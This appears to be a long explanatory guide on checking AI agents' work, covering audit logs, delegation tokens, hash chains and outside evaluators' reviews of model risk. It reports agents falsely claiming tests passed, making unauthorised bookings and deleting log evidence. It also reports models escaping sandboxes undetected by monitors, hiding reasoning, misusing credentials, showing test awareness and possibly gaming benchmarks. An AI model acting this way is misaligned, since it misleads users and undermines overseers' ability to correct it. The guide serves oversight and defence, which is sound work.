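Of the people who thought the agent's output didn't match what they expected, 24% noticed an attack, compared with 7% of the others. This is partly circular, because noticing an attack is largely a matter of spotting a mismatch. But it does suggest that it helps to work out roughly what a good answer would look like before reading the agent's.

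### Looking at the changed thing itself

The most direct check is to look at whatever the agent was supposed to change. A user whose agent reports archiving 312 newsletters should open the archive. They should also open the sent folder and the list of filters, because the report may omit changes that the agent treated as minor. For documents and code, a comparison tool can list every difference between the old and new versions, including any the agent didn't report.

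The check also has to look at the right thing. The health check behind "deployed and healthy" was real, but it tested the older version. A user should look up a booking on the hotel's own site and open the copy of a contract that the client will receive. Counting items before the job can also help. If a folder held 412 invoices before the job and holds 409 afterwards, something is wrong, even if the agent reports success.

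Tests can check code or a spreadsheet faster than a person can, but they are reliable only if the agent didn't write them. In the experiment with rules files, Dhuri kept a set of tests hidden from the agents. In 11 of the 36 steps that Codex CLI did with the rules file, it reported that the task was complete and all tests passed, but fewer than half of the hidden tests passed. The agent had added a requirement that wasn't in the task and passed its own tests, which were written to fit that requirement.

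The 11 steps show that an agent can pass its own tests after misunderstanding the job, but not how common this is, because they came from only four small programs and the hidden tests followed Dhuri's own reading of the task. A user should decide on the tests, or at least on some correct answers, before the work starts and keep them where the agent can't change them. For a spreadsheet of expenses, three rows worked out by hand may be enough to reveal a wrong formula.

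A user can also ask for evidence that is quick to verify. If an agent reports that all the invoices match except four, a list of those four with their invoice and page numbers is easier to check than the summary alone. Opening the original page is better than relying on the agent's quotation or screenshot, which could also be wrong.

Yang, He and colleagues recommend that an agent claiming success state which version the claim applies to, the conditions under which it checked the claim, the record that supports it, and anything still unchecked. In one of their cases, an agent tested a plug-in with a stand-in for the main program and assured the user that it should start normally, but it hung as soon as the user tried it. It would have been more useful for the agent to report that the plug-in had passed a test with the stand-in and that nobody had yet tried it in the real program. The researchers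 haven't tested whether reports like this lead people to make better decisions, but the user would at least know where to look first.

### Sampling finished work

If a job consists of hundreds of similar items, the user can check a random sample. If a share *q* of the items is wrong, *n* checks find at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*, the same formula as for errors in a long job.

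Suppose an agent has sorted 400 messages and got 5% of them wrong, which is 20 messages. The chance that 20 random checks all happen to land on correct ones is 0.95^20, or about 36%. So the user will find at least one error about 64% of the time. More checks improve the odds:

| Share of items wrong | 10 checks | 20 checks | 59 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 18% | 45% |
| 5% | 40% | 64% | 95% |
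| 20% | 89% | 99% | Over 99% |

Checking 59 messages at ten seconds each takes about ten minutes. Sampling can quickly show that an agent has done a job badly, but it is likely to miss a rare mistake. If you find no errors in 20 checks, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%, with 95% confidence.

Finding one error in 20 doesn't establish the error rate either, since it is consistent with anything from about 0.1% to 25%. The user should correct the error and then look for its cause. If the agent filed a letter from the bank with the newsletters, it may have done the same with every letter from that bank, and the user can find them all by searching for the sender.

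The user has to choose the sample, because an agent asked for examples of its work might pick the clearest cases. The sample should also come from everything the job covered, since an item the agent overlooked won't appear in its list of finished items. In OverclaimBench, someone who sampled only the files an agent had discussed would have missed the ones it hadn't opened.

A random sample can miss important items, so the user should check all of those. With the inbox, this could mean checking every message from the bank, the accountant and the tax office, then a random sample of the rest. It is also better to check before the changes take effect, for example while they are still in a staged copy.

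A review needs a different kind of check, because its main fault is usually something it missed. Users can test for this by planting defects. Before asking an agent to look for mistakes in 200 expense claims, they could put five known mistakes into a copy. An agent that catches only 60% of such mistakes would find all five about 8% of the time, so finding all five is reasonable evidence that the agent was thorough, at least with mistakes of that kind. If it misses one, the user knows that the review has gaps, even if the agent reports that it was complete.

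### Which work is easy to check

Some work is much easier to check than to do. An agent might search for an hour to find a flight under $300 that arrives before noon, but the user can confirm the price and the arrival time in a minute. A meeting time that works for eight people is also easy to check, as is a fix for a bug that the user knows how to trigger. These jobs suit an agent even if it often fails, because the user loses very little time on a wrong answer.

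Even so, the user can't easily confirm that the flight was the cheapest. An agent can show that something exists by pointing to it, but to check that nothing better exists, somebody has to repeat the search. This is why claims such as "no other problems", "all the relevant cases" and "the best price" take a lot of work to verify. The attack on the travel task exploited this. After the agent inflated one company's price, its recommendation looked sensible, and people had to look up the real fare to discover the fraud.

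If a summary of a long contract gives page numbers, the user can easily check it for false statements, but checking for omissions means reading the contract. Similarly, tests can show that code works in the cases they cover, but not that it is secure. The user may need a specialist to check a translation into a language they can't read, or advice whose results will take years to appear, at all.

Users can sometimes change the request to make the answer easier to check. They can ask for the five cheapest flights, with links and a list of the sites the agent searched, rather than the best flight. A user deciding which supplier to drop can ask for each supplier's late deliveries, with dates, and then make the decision themselves. If checking the answer would still take as long as doing the job, it makes sense to delegate only if the user can tolerate a mistake.

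### What visible reasoning adds

Many models write out some of their reasoning before they act. This text can show things that the finished work and the report don't. For example, it might show that an agent noticed a missing file and decided to guess its contents, or that it remembered the user's limit and exceeded it anyway. Reading the reasoning can therefore help the user tell a mistake from a deliberate overstep.

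The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, uses *monitorability* to mean how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence (full definition in *Technical primer*, 2026). Many products show users only a summary of the model's reasoning, so the full text is mostly useful to the companies that run the models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which one model reviews another's actions and reasoning and can stop it before it does harm.

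This evidence is getting weaker. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind AISI's findings, reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

One reason is that models can do more without writing anything down. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit was about six minutes for the models AISI had tested before. Deciding to skip a tedious file presumably takes much less thought than that, so an agent might do it without leaving any trace in its written reasoning.

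Recent models are also better at keeping particular content out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to, although sustaining this over tens of thousands of words is still difficult. AISI tested only what models could do when instructed, so its results don't show how often agents leave things out in ordinary use.

A monitor can't make up for this just by watching what the agent does, either. AISI told models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. These figures exclude the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, and AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

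Visible reasoning is therefore more useful for raising suspicion than for removing it. If an agent writes that it will guess the contents of a missing file, the user has reason to check everything that depends on that file. The user still needs to check the work even when the reasoning mentions no such problem.

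## Records that show what was done and who authorized it

Jason Yeh, an investor, asked an AI assistant called Instinct to check which restaurants had a table free for dinner. According to *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?* (Vogel, 2026), the assistant went ahead and made a booking, and Yeh faced a $200 fee for cancelling it, which he hadn't agreed to. Yeh would have found the unwanted booking by checking the agent's work. To dispute the fee, he would also need to show what happened, which agent did it, who authorized it, and whether the booking was within the limits he had set.

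An *audit log* is a record of actions, kept so that someone can later check what was done and who authorized it. Yeh would want his log to show that he asked the agent only to find a table and that it sent a booking request anyway. Many logs can't even show whether a person or an agent made the request.

### When every entry names the user

Many agents get into an account with the user's own password, key or token. If such an agent emails a contract to the wrong client, the mail server records that the user sent it, just as it would if the user had sent it by hand.

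The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) calls this sharing of credentials the most pressing security threat to agent systems today. (NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the Foundation is a nonprofit that maintains standards for signing in to online services.) The Foundation's members had seen private equity firms give agents the partners' logins to read email and files during company takeovers. At some insurance companies, agents were deciding claims while signed in as human adjusters. In both cases, the logs attributed the agents' work to people.

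When an agent shares its user's login, the log doesn't show which of them leaked a file, so an employee can't use it to prove that the agent did it and can blame the agent for a leak of their own. The agent is also harder to stop, because cancelling its access cancels the user's too. Security software works less well, because it is designed to look for unusual behaviour on logins that each belong to one person.

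The harness usually keeps its own log, which separates the agent's tool calls from the user's actions. But a bank or a client has little reason to trust a file on the user's computer, and an agent that runs with all the user's permissions may be able to edit the log. In the study by Li, Dai and colleagues, a compromised mail agent deleted the evidence of what it had sent.

Services have the same difficulty. Vogel writes that in October 2026, major financial institutions reported that personal agents were operating inside customers' online accounts, and one agent had called a bank without authorization to file a complaint. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on agents and identity, warns that companies may struggle to tell a customer's agent from the customer, especially if the two share a login.

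### Giving the agent its own credentials

The obvious remedy is for the agent to sign in as itself and prove that it is acting for the user. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation*, propose a way to do this with systems that websites already use. A service that deals with the agent should be able to verify that it is an AI agent, that it represents a particular person, and that this person has permitted what it is trying to do. The proposal has four steps:

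1. The user signs in to an identity provider, a service that confirms who people are to other websites. The provider issues an ID token, which is a signed digital statement about the user.
2. The user registers the agent with the same provider, which gives the agent an identity of its own. The company that supplies the agent could do this in the background.
3. The user issues a delegation token that authorizes this agent to do certain tasks.
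4. The agent presents its credentials to a website, which can check them with the provider before doing anything.

The agent's own token can also state what the agent cannot do. South and colleagues imagine a physician's agent that reads only text and signs in to a medical portal with the physician's login. The portal gives it a patient's full records, including a video from a specialist, and the agent makes a diagnosis without the video. If the portal had received a token stating that the agent reads only text, it could have prompted a person to watch the video.

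*Authenticated Delegation* is a position paper that describes an untested design, but part of that design already exists as an internet standard. OAuth lets a user give an app limited access to an account without handing over the password, as with Google's scopes for Gmail. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, extends OAuth so that a program can trade one token for another when it needs to call a further service.

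The OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange standard (RFC 8693) distinguishes *impersonation* from *delegation*. When an agent impersonates the user, the service it contacts can't tell it from the user. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the service knows that it is acting for the user. To request delegation, a program sends a *subject token*, which represents the user, and an *actor token*, which represents the agent. The actor token is optional, and without it the new token can only impersonate. A company can therefore adopt the standard and still have logs that identify only the user.

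### One flight from request to purchase

Suppose a user tells a planning agent to buy a Friday flight to Lisbon that costs under $300 and arrives before noon. If the user pastes in their credit card number and asks the agent to stay within the budget, an attacker might steal the number through prompt injection, and nothing would enforce the budget. South and colleagues propose that the booking site store the card and enforce the spending limit.

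The user has already registered the agent, and now issues a delegation token for one flight on one booking site, valid for an hour. The planning agent finds a flight for $284 and hands the purchase to a payment agent. The payment agent contacts the authorization server, the system that issues tokens, and sends the token that represents the user along with its own. The server checks both. The user's token may include a field that lists who is allowed to act for the user, and the server can use this field to decide whether the payment agent qualifies. If it does, the server issues a new token with these fields:

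| Field | Value in this example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| sub | The user | The person the agent is acting for |
| act | The payment agent | The agent that is acting now |
| act, nested inside the first | The planning agent | An agent that acted earlier |
| aud | The booking site | The service that should accept the token |
| scope | Buy flights | What the token permits |
| exp | One minute from now | When the token expires |

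The payment agent presents this token, and the booking site sells it the ticket. The site can record that the payment agent bought the flight for the user after a handover from the planning agent. If the user complains about the purchase, everyone at least knows which software to investigate.

The $300 limit is missing from the table. The scope field holds simple labels whose meaning each service defines, and "buy flights" doesn't include a price. NIST's post mentions an extension called Rich Authorization Requests that allows more detailed permissions. Unless the limit reaches the booking site in some such form, the site can't enforce or record it.

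The history of handovers is also fairly weak evidence. Under the standard, a service must ignore earlier agents when it decides whether to allow a request, so the planning agent's name is only informational. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, point out that the standard has no common rules for preserving and checking this history across several exchanges. One server might keep the planning agent's name while another drops it.

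Cancelling the user's original token doesn't necessarily cancel the new token, because the standard doesn't link the two. Giving the new token a one-minute lifetime keeps that risk small. Delegation systems that only narrow an agent's authority at each handover, like DelegateGuard, need to add their own rule that cancelling the original token also cancels the new one.

A flawless chain of tokens wouldn't prove that the payment agent bought the right ticket, because every signature could be valid on a booking for the correct route but the wrong Friday.

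### What each entry should contain

To investigate a wrong booking, the user needs more than the names in the token. A useful entry for the flight might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Instruction | The user's exact words, with the time |
| Authority in force | One flight, under $300, on one site, until 15:00 |
| Who acted | The payment agent, after a handover from the planning agent, for the user |
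| Exact call | The purchase request, with the date, route, passenger and price |
| Result | The booking reference and the amount charged, or an error message |
| Approval | Who approved the purchase, when, and what they saw, or the saved rule that let it run |
| Software version | The model, the harness, its settings and the agent's standing instructions |

The log has to record the permissions in force when the agent acted, because users change them. If an agent buys a $400 ticket, the user raises the spending limit to $500 the next day, and the log holds only the purchase, nobody can tell whether the agent was authorized when it bought the ticket.

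South and colleagues suggest that a model could translate a user's plain instructions into exact rules for the user to review. For example, a user might allow an agent to edit everything about "project Alpha" except the financial folders, and the model would work out which folders those are. The log should keep both the user's instructions and the rules. If the agent opens a payroll file, the user can see whether the agent broke a rule or the rules failed to exclude that file.

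The OpenID Foundation wants services to log the final decision on each request, including refusals. Refused requests are worth recording even though they do no harm, because they show what an agent does when a limit blocks it, which is some of the best evidence about its intent.

A record needs to include an agent's standing instructions as well as the model's name, because two agents that run the same model can behave very differently under different instructions. The public still doesn't know what caused the deletion of William Baude's syllabus, but a single log entry with the exact deletion command and the software version would probably have ruled out at least one possible explanation.

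The harness or the outside service should write these entries, not the agent. Agents misreport their own work often enough that a log they wrote would have the same weakness as a completion report. An agent's stated reason for an action can still be a helpful clue if the log labels it as the agent's own account.

A record of an approval click proves that somebody clicked, but not that they understood what they were allowing. If the harness doesn't tie the approval to the exact action, the log may not even prove that the user approved the action that ran.

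### Linking entries with a hash chain

Anyone who can edit a log can change its past entries. A *hash chain* makes such changes detectable. It uses a hash function, *H*, to compute a short fingerprint of a text, the same kind that can tie an approval to an exact action. With a good hash function, finding a second text with the same fingerprint is impractical.

Each entry's fingerprint covers both the entry itself and the fingerprint before it:

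*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is the entry, *h*ᵢ is its fingerprint, and ‖ means the two pieces of text are joined end to end. The chain starts from a fixed value, *h*₀.

Suppose the payment agent broke the limit and paid $484 for the flight, and someone later changes the log to $284 to hide it. The fingerprints below are invented and much shorter than real ones:

| Entry | Fingerprint in the log | Fingerprint recomputed after the change |
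|---|---|---|
| *e*₁: The user authorizes one flight under $300 | 3fa2 | 3fa2 |
| *e*₂: The payment agent pays $484 (changed to $284) | 91c7 | d05e |
| *e*₃: The booking site confirms the ticket | 6b18 | 2e94 |

To check the log, a program recomputes each fingerprint from the top. The first one matches, but the second comes out as d05e where the log has 91c7, so somebody must have changed the log. The third doesn't match either, because it depends on the second. The same check would detect someone deleting *e*₂, swapping it with *e*₃ or inserting a new entry between them.

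The chain can't detect an entry that was already false when the harness wrote it, or an event that never reached the log. The OpenID Foundation notes that some tools can no longer monitor an agent's traffic when it switches from ordinary web requests to a continuous connection called a WebSocket. What the agent does over that connection may go unrecorded, and the chain will still pass every check.

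It also doesn't protect against someone who holds the whole log. After changing $484 to $284, they can replace 91c7 with d05e and 6b18 with 2e94, so that the three entries agree. That person could also remove *e*₃, since the first two entries form a valid chain without it.

The solution is to store the latest fingerprint somewhere the log's holder can't change it. If an outside party received 6b18 when the booking went through, a rewritten log that ends in 2e94 is obviously wrong. One short fingerprint protects every entry before it, and the outside party never has to see the log. Entries made since the last fingerprint was stored aren't protected, so a company that stores one every hour leaves up to an hour of its log open to rewriting. A private user's software could send the fingerprint to a second email account that the agent can't access.

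### Standards in late 2026

Individual companies can build all of this now, but their systems may not work together. A user's planning agent might come from one company, the payment agent from another, and the booking site from a third. As of mid-2026, no standards body had ratified a single standard for agent identity, according to Forkast's *What is agent identity* (2026).

NIST started its AI Agent Standards Initiative on February 17, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). Earlier that month, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, outlined a NIST project to demonstrate how existing standards could work for agents. They asked the public how agents could keep tamper-proof logs and how to tie an agent's actions back to a person's authorization, and received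 more than 600 formal responses. But Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), the listing for a November conference session, still described the demonstration as planned.

Some related work is further along. In September, NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. In October, it published a post by Booth and others, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. That month it also published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) with two US security agencies, NSA and CISA. One of its ten voluntary practices is to collect, retain and analyse evidence. The practices are mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though they may also apply to those that deploy them.

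Private users will probably wait longest for such records. Booth and colleagues limited the first phase of their project to companies, which have more control over their agents and the systems those agents use. According to NIST's August post, the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets sign-in standards, is looking at credentials that would bind an agent to its user, but this work is at an early stage.

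The technical proposals for naming an agent in a token are also drafts. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) notes that existing specifications lack a consistent way to represent an agent that acts for someone else. Prasad and colleagues offer six ways to record a chain of agents, and these differ in how much of the chain they disclose. Neither draft deals with a problem that the OpenID Foundation raises. If an agent serves a chat channel of twelve people with different permissions, current standards can't express whose permissions apply.

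For purchases, a more specific approach is the *signed payment mandate*, a statement of what the agent may buy, which the user signs and the merchant can keep as proof. Google announced a system of this kind, the Agent Payments Protocol, in September 2025. A user who is present at the purchase signs the exact basket and price. Otherwise, the user signs conditions in advance. The signed basket is much stronger evidence of what the user wanted, because conditions such as "under $300 and arrives before noon" would also cover a flight the user may not have wanted, with two changes and a night in an airport.

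### How many organizations can audit their agents

*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. In it, 84% said they could see how AI systems access their data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. These figures are self-reported, and the true figure may well be lower. An organization may not discover what its logs lack until it tries to reconstruct an incident.

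Vogel describes an exercise in which senior executives worked through a crisis at a fictional company whose audit trails weren't detailed enough to reconstruct what an agent had done. The scenario was written for training, so it doesn't show how common the problem is, but people who develop and deploy agents evidently found it realistic enough to practise on.

Logging is becoming more important as organizations hand more decisions to AI. In the same survey, 70% of respondents said they let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier, and 62% agreed they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. About a quarter had seen an agent start an action that nobody had approved.

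How long an organization keeps its logs also matters. The security firm Manifold has compiled a public record of 59 agent incidents since July 2025. Vogel reports that the median incident took 70 days to become public and that security controls detected only 11 of the 59. If the companies involved had deleted their logs after a month, the evidence for at least half of these incidents could have been gone before outsiders knew to ask for it, though some companies may have known about an incident well before it became public.

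### Who pays when an agent exceeds its authority

In the law of agency, which covers people who act for others, the person who gives the authority is called the *principal*. South and colleagues explain that under the doctrine of *apparent authority*, a principal can be responsible for an act they never authorized if a reasonable outsider would think the agent was authorized to do it. The rule exists so that a shopkeeper doesn't have to investigate every assistant who comes in with a company's order.

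Nobody knows exactly how courts will apply this to software. If they treat an AI agent like a human one, a private instruction to spend less than $300 may not protect the user from a merchant who had no way of knowing about it. The user's log would prove that the agent broke the limit, but the user might still owe the money. The log would be more useful in a claim against the company that supplied the agent.

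A delegation token could change the outcome, because the merchant would have been able to see the $300 limit and would have trouble arguing that it reasonably believed the agent could spend $484. Users therefore have a reason to put their limits where other parties can check them, and not just in the instructions to the agent. But the records can also count against the user. If the log shows that the user approved the $484 ticket, a complaint that the agent acted alone is unlikely to succeed.

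Air Canada argued in 2024 that it wasn't liable for information its website's chatbot had given a customer, but a tribunal in British Columbia disagreed. The chatbot only gave information, so the case doesn't settle what happens when an agent exceeds the limits its user set. Vogel writes that California law now prevents companies from avoiding civil liability by arguing that an AI acted autonomously.

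In the United States, 49 states have also adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law on electronic contracts. Under the Act, if two parties agree on a procedure for catching errors and only one follows it, that party may be able to avoid the consequences of an error the procedure would have caught. A log that shows who followed the procedure could therefore determine who bears the loss.

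### Privacy and unread logs

A complete log of an inbox agent's work contains much of the inbox, including messages from people who never agreed to have them logged. If the log is on a company's servers, the user has to trust that company to protect it and delete it on request. One person who tested Instinct couldn't get his data deleted, according to reporting that Vogel cites. Logs also attract thieves because people often leave keys and tokens readable in them, as NIST warns.

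Delegation credentials create another record, since the identity provider may learn which services a user's agents contact. South and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal could strengthen a few large providers and make surveillance easier, but argue that an imperfect system would still improve security now. That argument is reasonable for a company that handles other people's money, but weaker for someone who wants an agent to sort recipes.

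The simplest protection is to record less. Jones and colleagues recommend putting only necessary information in a token and sometimes replacing the user's name with a pseudonym. A log can similarly record that the agent archived message 2,041 without copying the message.

Deleting private text later is harder if the log is a hash chain, because an old entry no longer matches its fingerprint once anything is removed from it. Designers can avoid this by storing the text elsewhere and putting only its fingerprint in the entry, so the user can delete the text without breaking the chain. However, someone could still work out a short text from its fingerprint by guessing. An ordinary computer could try every ten-digit phone number within hours to find the one that matches. Adding a long random number to the text before computing its fingerprint prevents this, as long as the user deletes the number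 along with the text.

Few users are likely to read their logs. At ten seconds an entry, the log of a 500-action job would take almost an hour and a half to read, and any damage would have been done by then. An unread log is still worth keeping because users can search it when a booking turns out to be wrong, and because tools can't check completion reports without a record to compare them with. A weekly list of purchases, sent messages, permanent deletions and refused requests would be short enough for most people to read regularly.

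## What outside evaluators can tell a user

Most of the actions in a log reveal little about an agent's intent, and a user can't run a thousand trials or read the model's full reasoning. Developers can do both, and they let some outside organizations do part of this work.

When developers release a new model, they often publish a *system card*, a document that describes how they tested it. System cards often include outside evaluators' findings too. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of deception, attempts to undermine oversight, and *scheming* (pursuing a hidden goal while appearing to cooperate). Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists similar tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, in which Apollo compared the model with recent OpenAI models and pre-release versions.

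Outside tests before a release can be quite limited. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model still misread some nuanced instructions, but the tasks weren't hard enough for METR to put an upper limit on its abilities. These tests measured capability, and METR's most useful work on intent is its review of Anthropic's own argument that its models are safe.

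### METR's review of the August risk report

Anthropic made that argument in its *Risk Report*, published in August 2026. One part is about whether misaligned models could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic argues that its models probably can't do much serious harm unnoticed, that its tests are very unlikely to have missed severe and widespread misalignment, and that its safeguards would probably stop some of the harm if such misalignment had gone undetected. It concludes that the risk is low.

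In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, with Anthropic's conclusion about the risk. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples left out of the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

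METR agreed that the risk was low but did not vouch for the models' intent. A headline saying an independent evaluator found the risk low would be accurate, but most readers would probably misunderstand it.

METR's review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and its feedback didn't change METR's conclusions.

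"Low" here also refers to the risk of catastrophes, which Anthropic considers less likely to come from customers' use of its models than from use inside the company. Archiving a tax letter against instructions poses no such risk, so an agent could overstep like that in one job out of five and still get the same rating.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. For example, it noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR agreed because of other evidence that the model couldn't do the work, including its own tests.

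### Why the reassurance weakens

Suppose a model has dangerous aims with probability *i*, could act on them successfully with probability *c* if nothing stopped it, and would get past the safeguards with probability *s*. The risk is then roughly

*i* × *c* × *s*

With invented values of 5%, 1% and 50%, the risk is one in 4,000. If a more capable successor raises *c* from 1% to 40%, the risk becomes one in 100, even with no new evidence of bad intent. To bring it back to one in 4,000 with the same safeguards, researchers would need evidence that *i* was about 0.125% instead of 5%. METR didn't think Anthropic's report provided strong evidence of that kind.

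METR has for some time agreed with Anthropic partly because the models' capabilities were limited, including when it reviewed Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (METR, 2025). Since then, the margin seems to have shrunk. A blog post on the August report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low". It also notes that models had reached the top of Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability, so those tests can no longer show much about the models' limits. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

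People reasonably give an agent more authority as it gets better at the work, but that improvement also removes the main reason METR gave for not worrying about the agent's intent.

### How to read a system-card figure

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a test in which Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted the scenarios in which they used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5 in 39%.

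The 3.1% rate at which Mythos 5.2 misused a password comes from a staged situation that, as with AuthorizationBench, ordinary jobs may rarely create. It is therefore not an estimate of how often the model will misuse a password in ordinary jobs. Anthropic made a similar point in 2025, when it said in a passage quoted by VentureBeat that its alignment tests use simulated, high-stakes situations "rather than ordinary use cases".

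To estimate an everyday rate, a user would also need to know how often their own jobs create the same opportunity. If one job in 200 does, and the agent behaves as it did in the test, 3.1% means about one misuse in 6,500 jobs. If the user leaves old passwords where the agent can find them, and one job in five creates the opportunity, it is about one in 160. In this example, the user's handling of old passwords changes the rate forty-fold, which is more than the difference between the two Mythos models.

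The figure also covers only one kind of overstep, so it can't show how often Mythos 5.2 would send an email without permission or delete a colleague's files.

Comparisons between models are more informative than a single percentage if the test stayed the same. A fall from 39% to 3.1% is far too large to be noise. The gap between 3.1% and 3.3% means very little, because chance could move either figure by about a percentage point even with 1,000 scenarios per model.

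The large fall is harder to explain. The newer model may respect limits better, or it may have learned to do well on tests of this kind. Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has just taught models to game alignment benchmarks. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK's AISI disagreed over whether newer models showed a similar improvement because of training or because they knew they were being evaluated, though both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested.

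### When a model suspects a test

According to AISI's December report on monitoring, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model's recognition that it may be in a test is called *test awareness*.

A researcher might test two agents, only one of which ever uses passwords it wasn't given. That agent does so half the time when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If both agents suspect a test in 96 of 100 runs, it will misuse a password about twice, while the other agent never will. The researcher might reasonably report a 2% rate for the agent that misuses passwords, but in a real mailbox, where it suspects nothing, the rate would be 50%.

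Looking only at the four runs in which the agent showed no suspicion of a test would avoid this error but leave almost no data. Even if the agent behaved perfectly in all four, its true rate of misuse without suspicion could be as high as 53%, with 95% confidence. A model may also suspect a test without writing that down, so the agent may have been suspicious in some of those four runs too.

None of this shows that Mythos 5.2 behaves worse when it thinks nobody is testing it. A model can consider that it's being tested without believing it, and a capable one should notice when an invented company has three employees and no past emails. Even a model that knows it's being tested may behave the same way when it isn't. Suspicion could even make a model look worse than it is, because an agent that thinks the files are fake has less reason to be careful with them.

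Test awareness mostly means that researchers know less than their results suggest. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and that Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Test awareness was already the main point on which METR (2026) disagreed with Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in March.

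### Evaluators inside the companies

An outside evaluator with more access can look at evidence other than staged tests, such as how a company trains its models and what its monitoring catches. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the team's six members have company equipment and a workspace. In November, OpenAI described its arrangements with four organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

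The terms affect how much the public will learn:

| Arrangement | Access | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of the risk report, on older terms | Anthropic's internal report | Anthropic could veto or redact it, but did neither |
| METR inside Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | Anthropic can't veto reports but can require narrow redactions |
| Anthropic's other evaluators | Less than METR's | Their rights to publish are more limited |
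| Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI | Within an agreed scope | They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

A developer can redact much of an evaluator's evidence even when its grounds for redaction are narrow. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

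That is much better than cutting material without saying so, because readers know where the gaps are. They still can't check whether METR interpreted the missing evidence well, and METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that outside scientists can form their own views and tell good evaluators from overly friendly ones. A company has a fair reason to protect its trade secrets, but protecting more of them means its users have to take more on trust.

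The power to delay publication also matters, because a finding published in March is little help to a user choosing an agent in December, and the company may have replaced the model by then.

### Are the evaluators independent enough?

Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. SE Gyges doesn't think that is enough. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has also acknowledged that some of its people have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

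The objection about authority is hard to answer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't make its supervisors leave. METR can only publish what it finds and hope that somebody acts on it.

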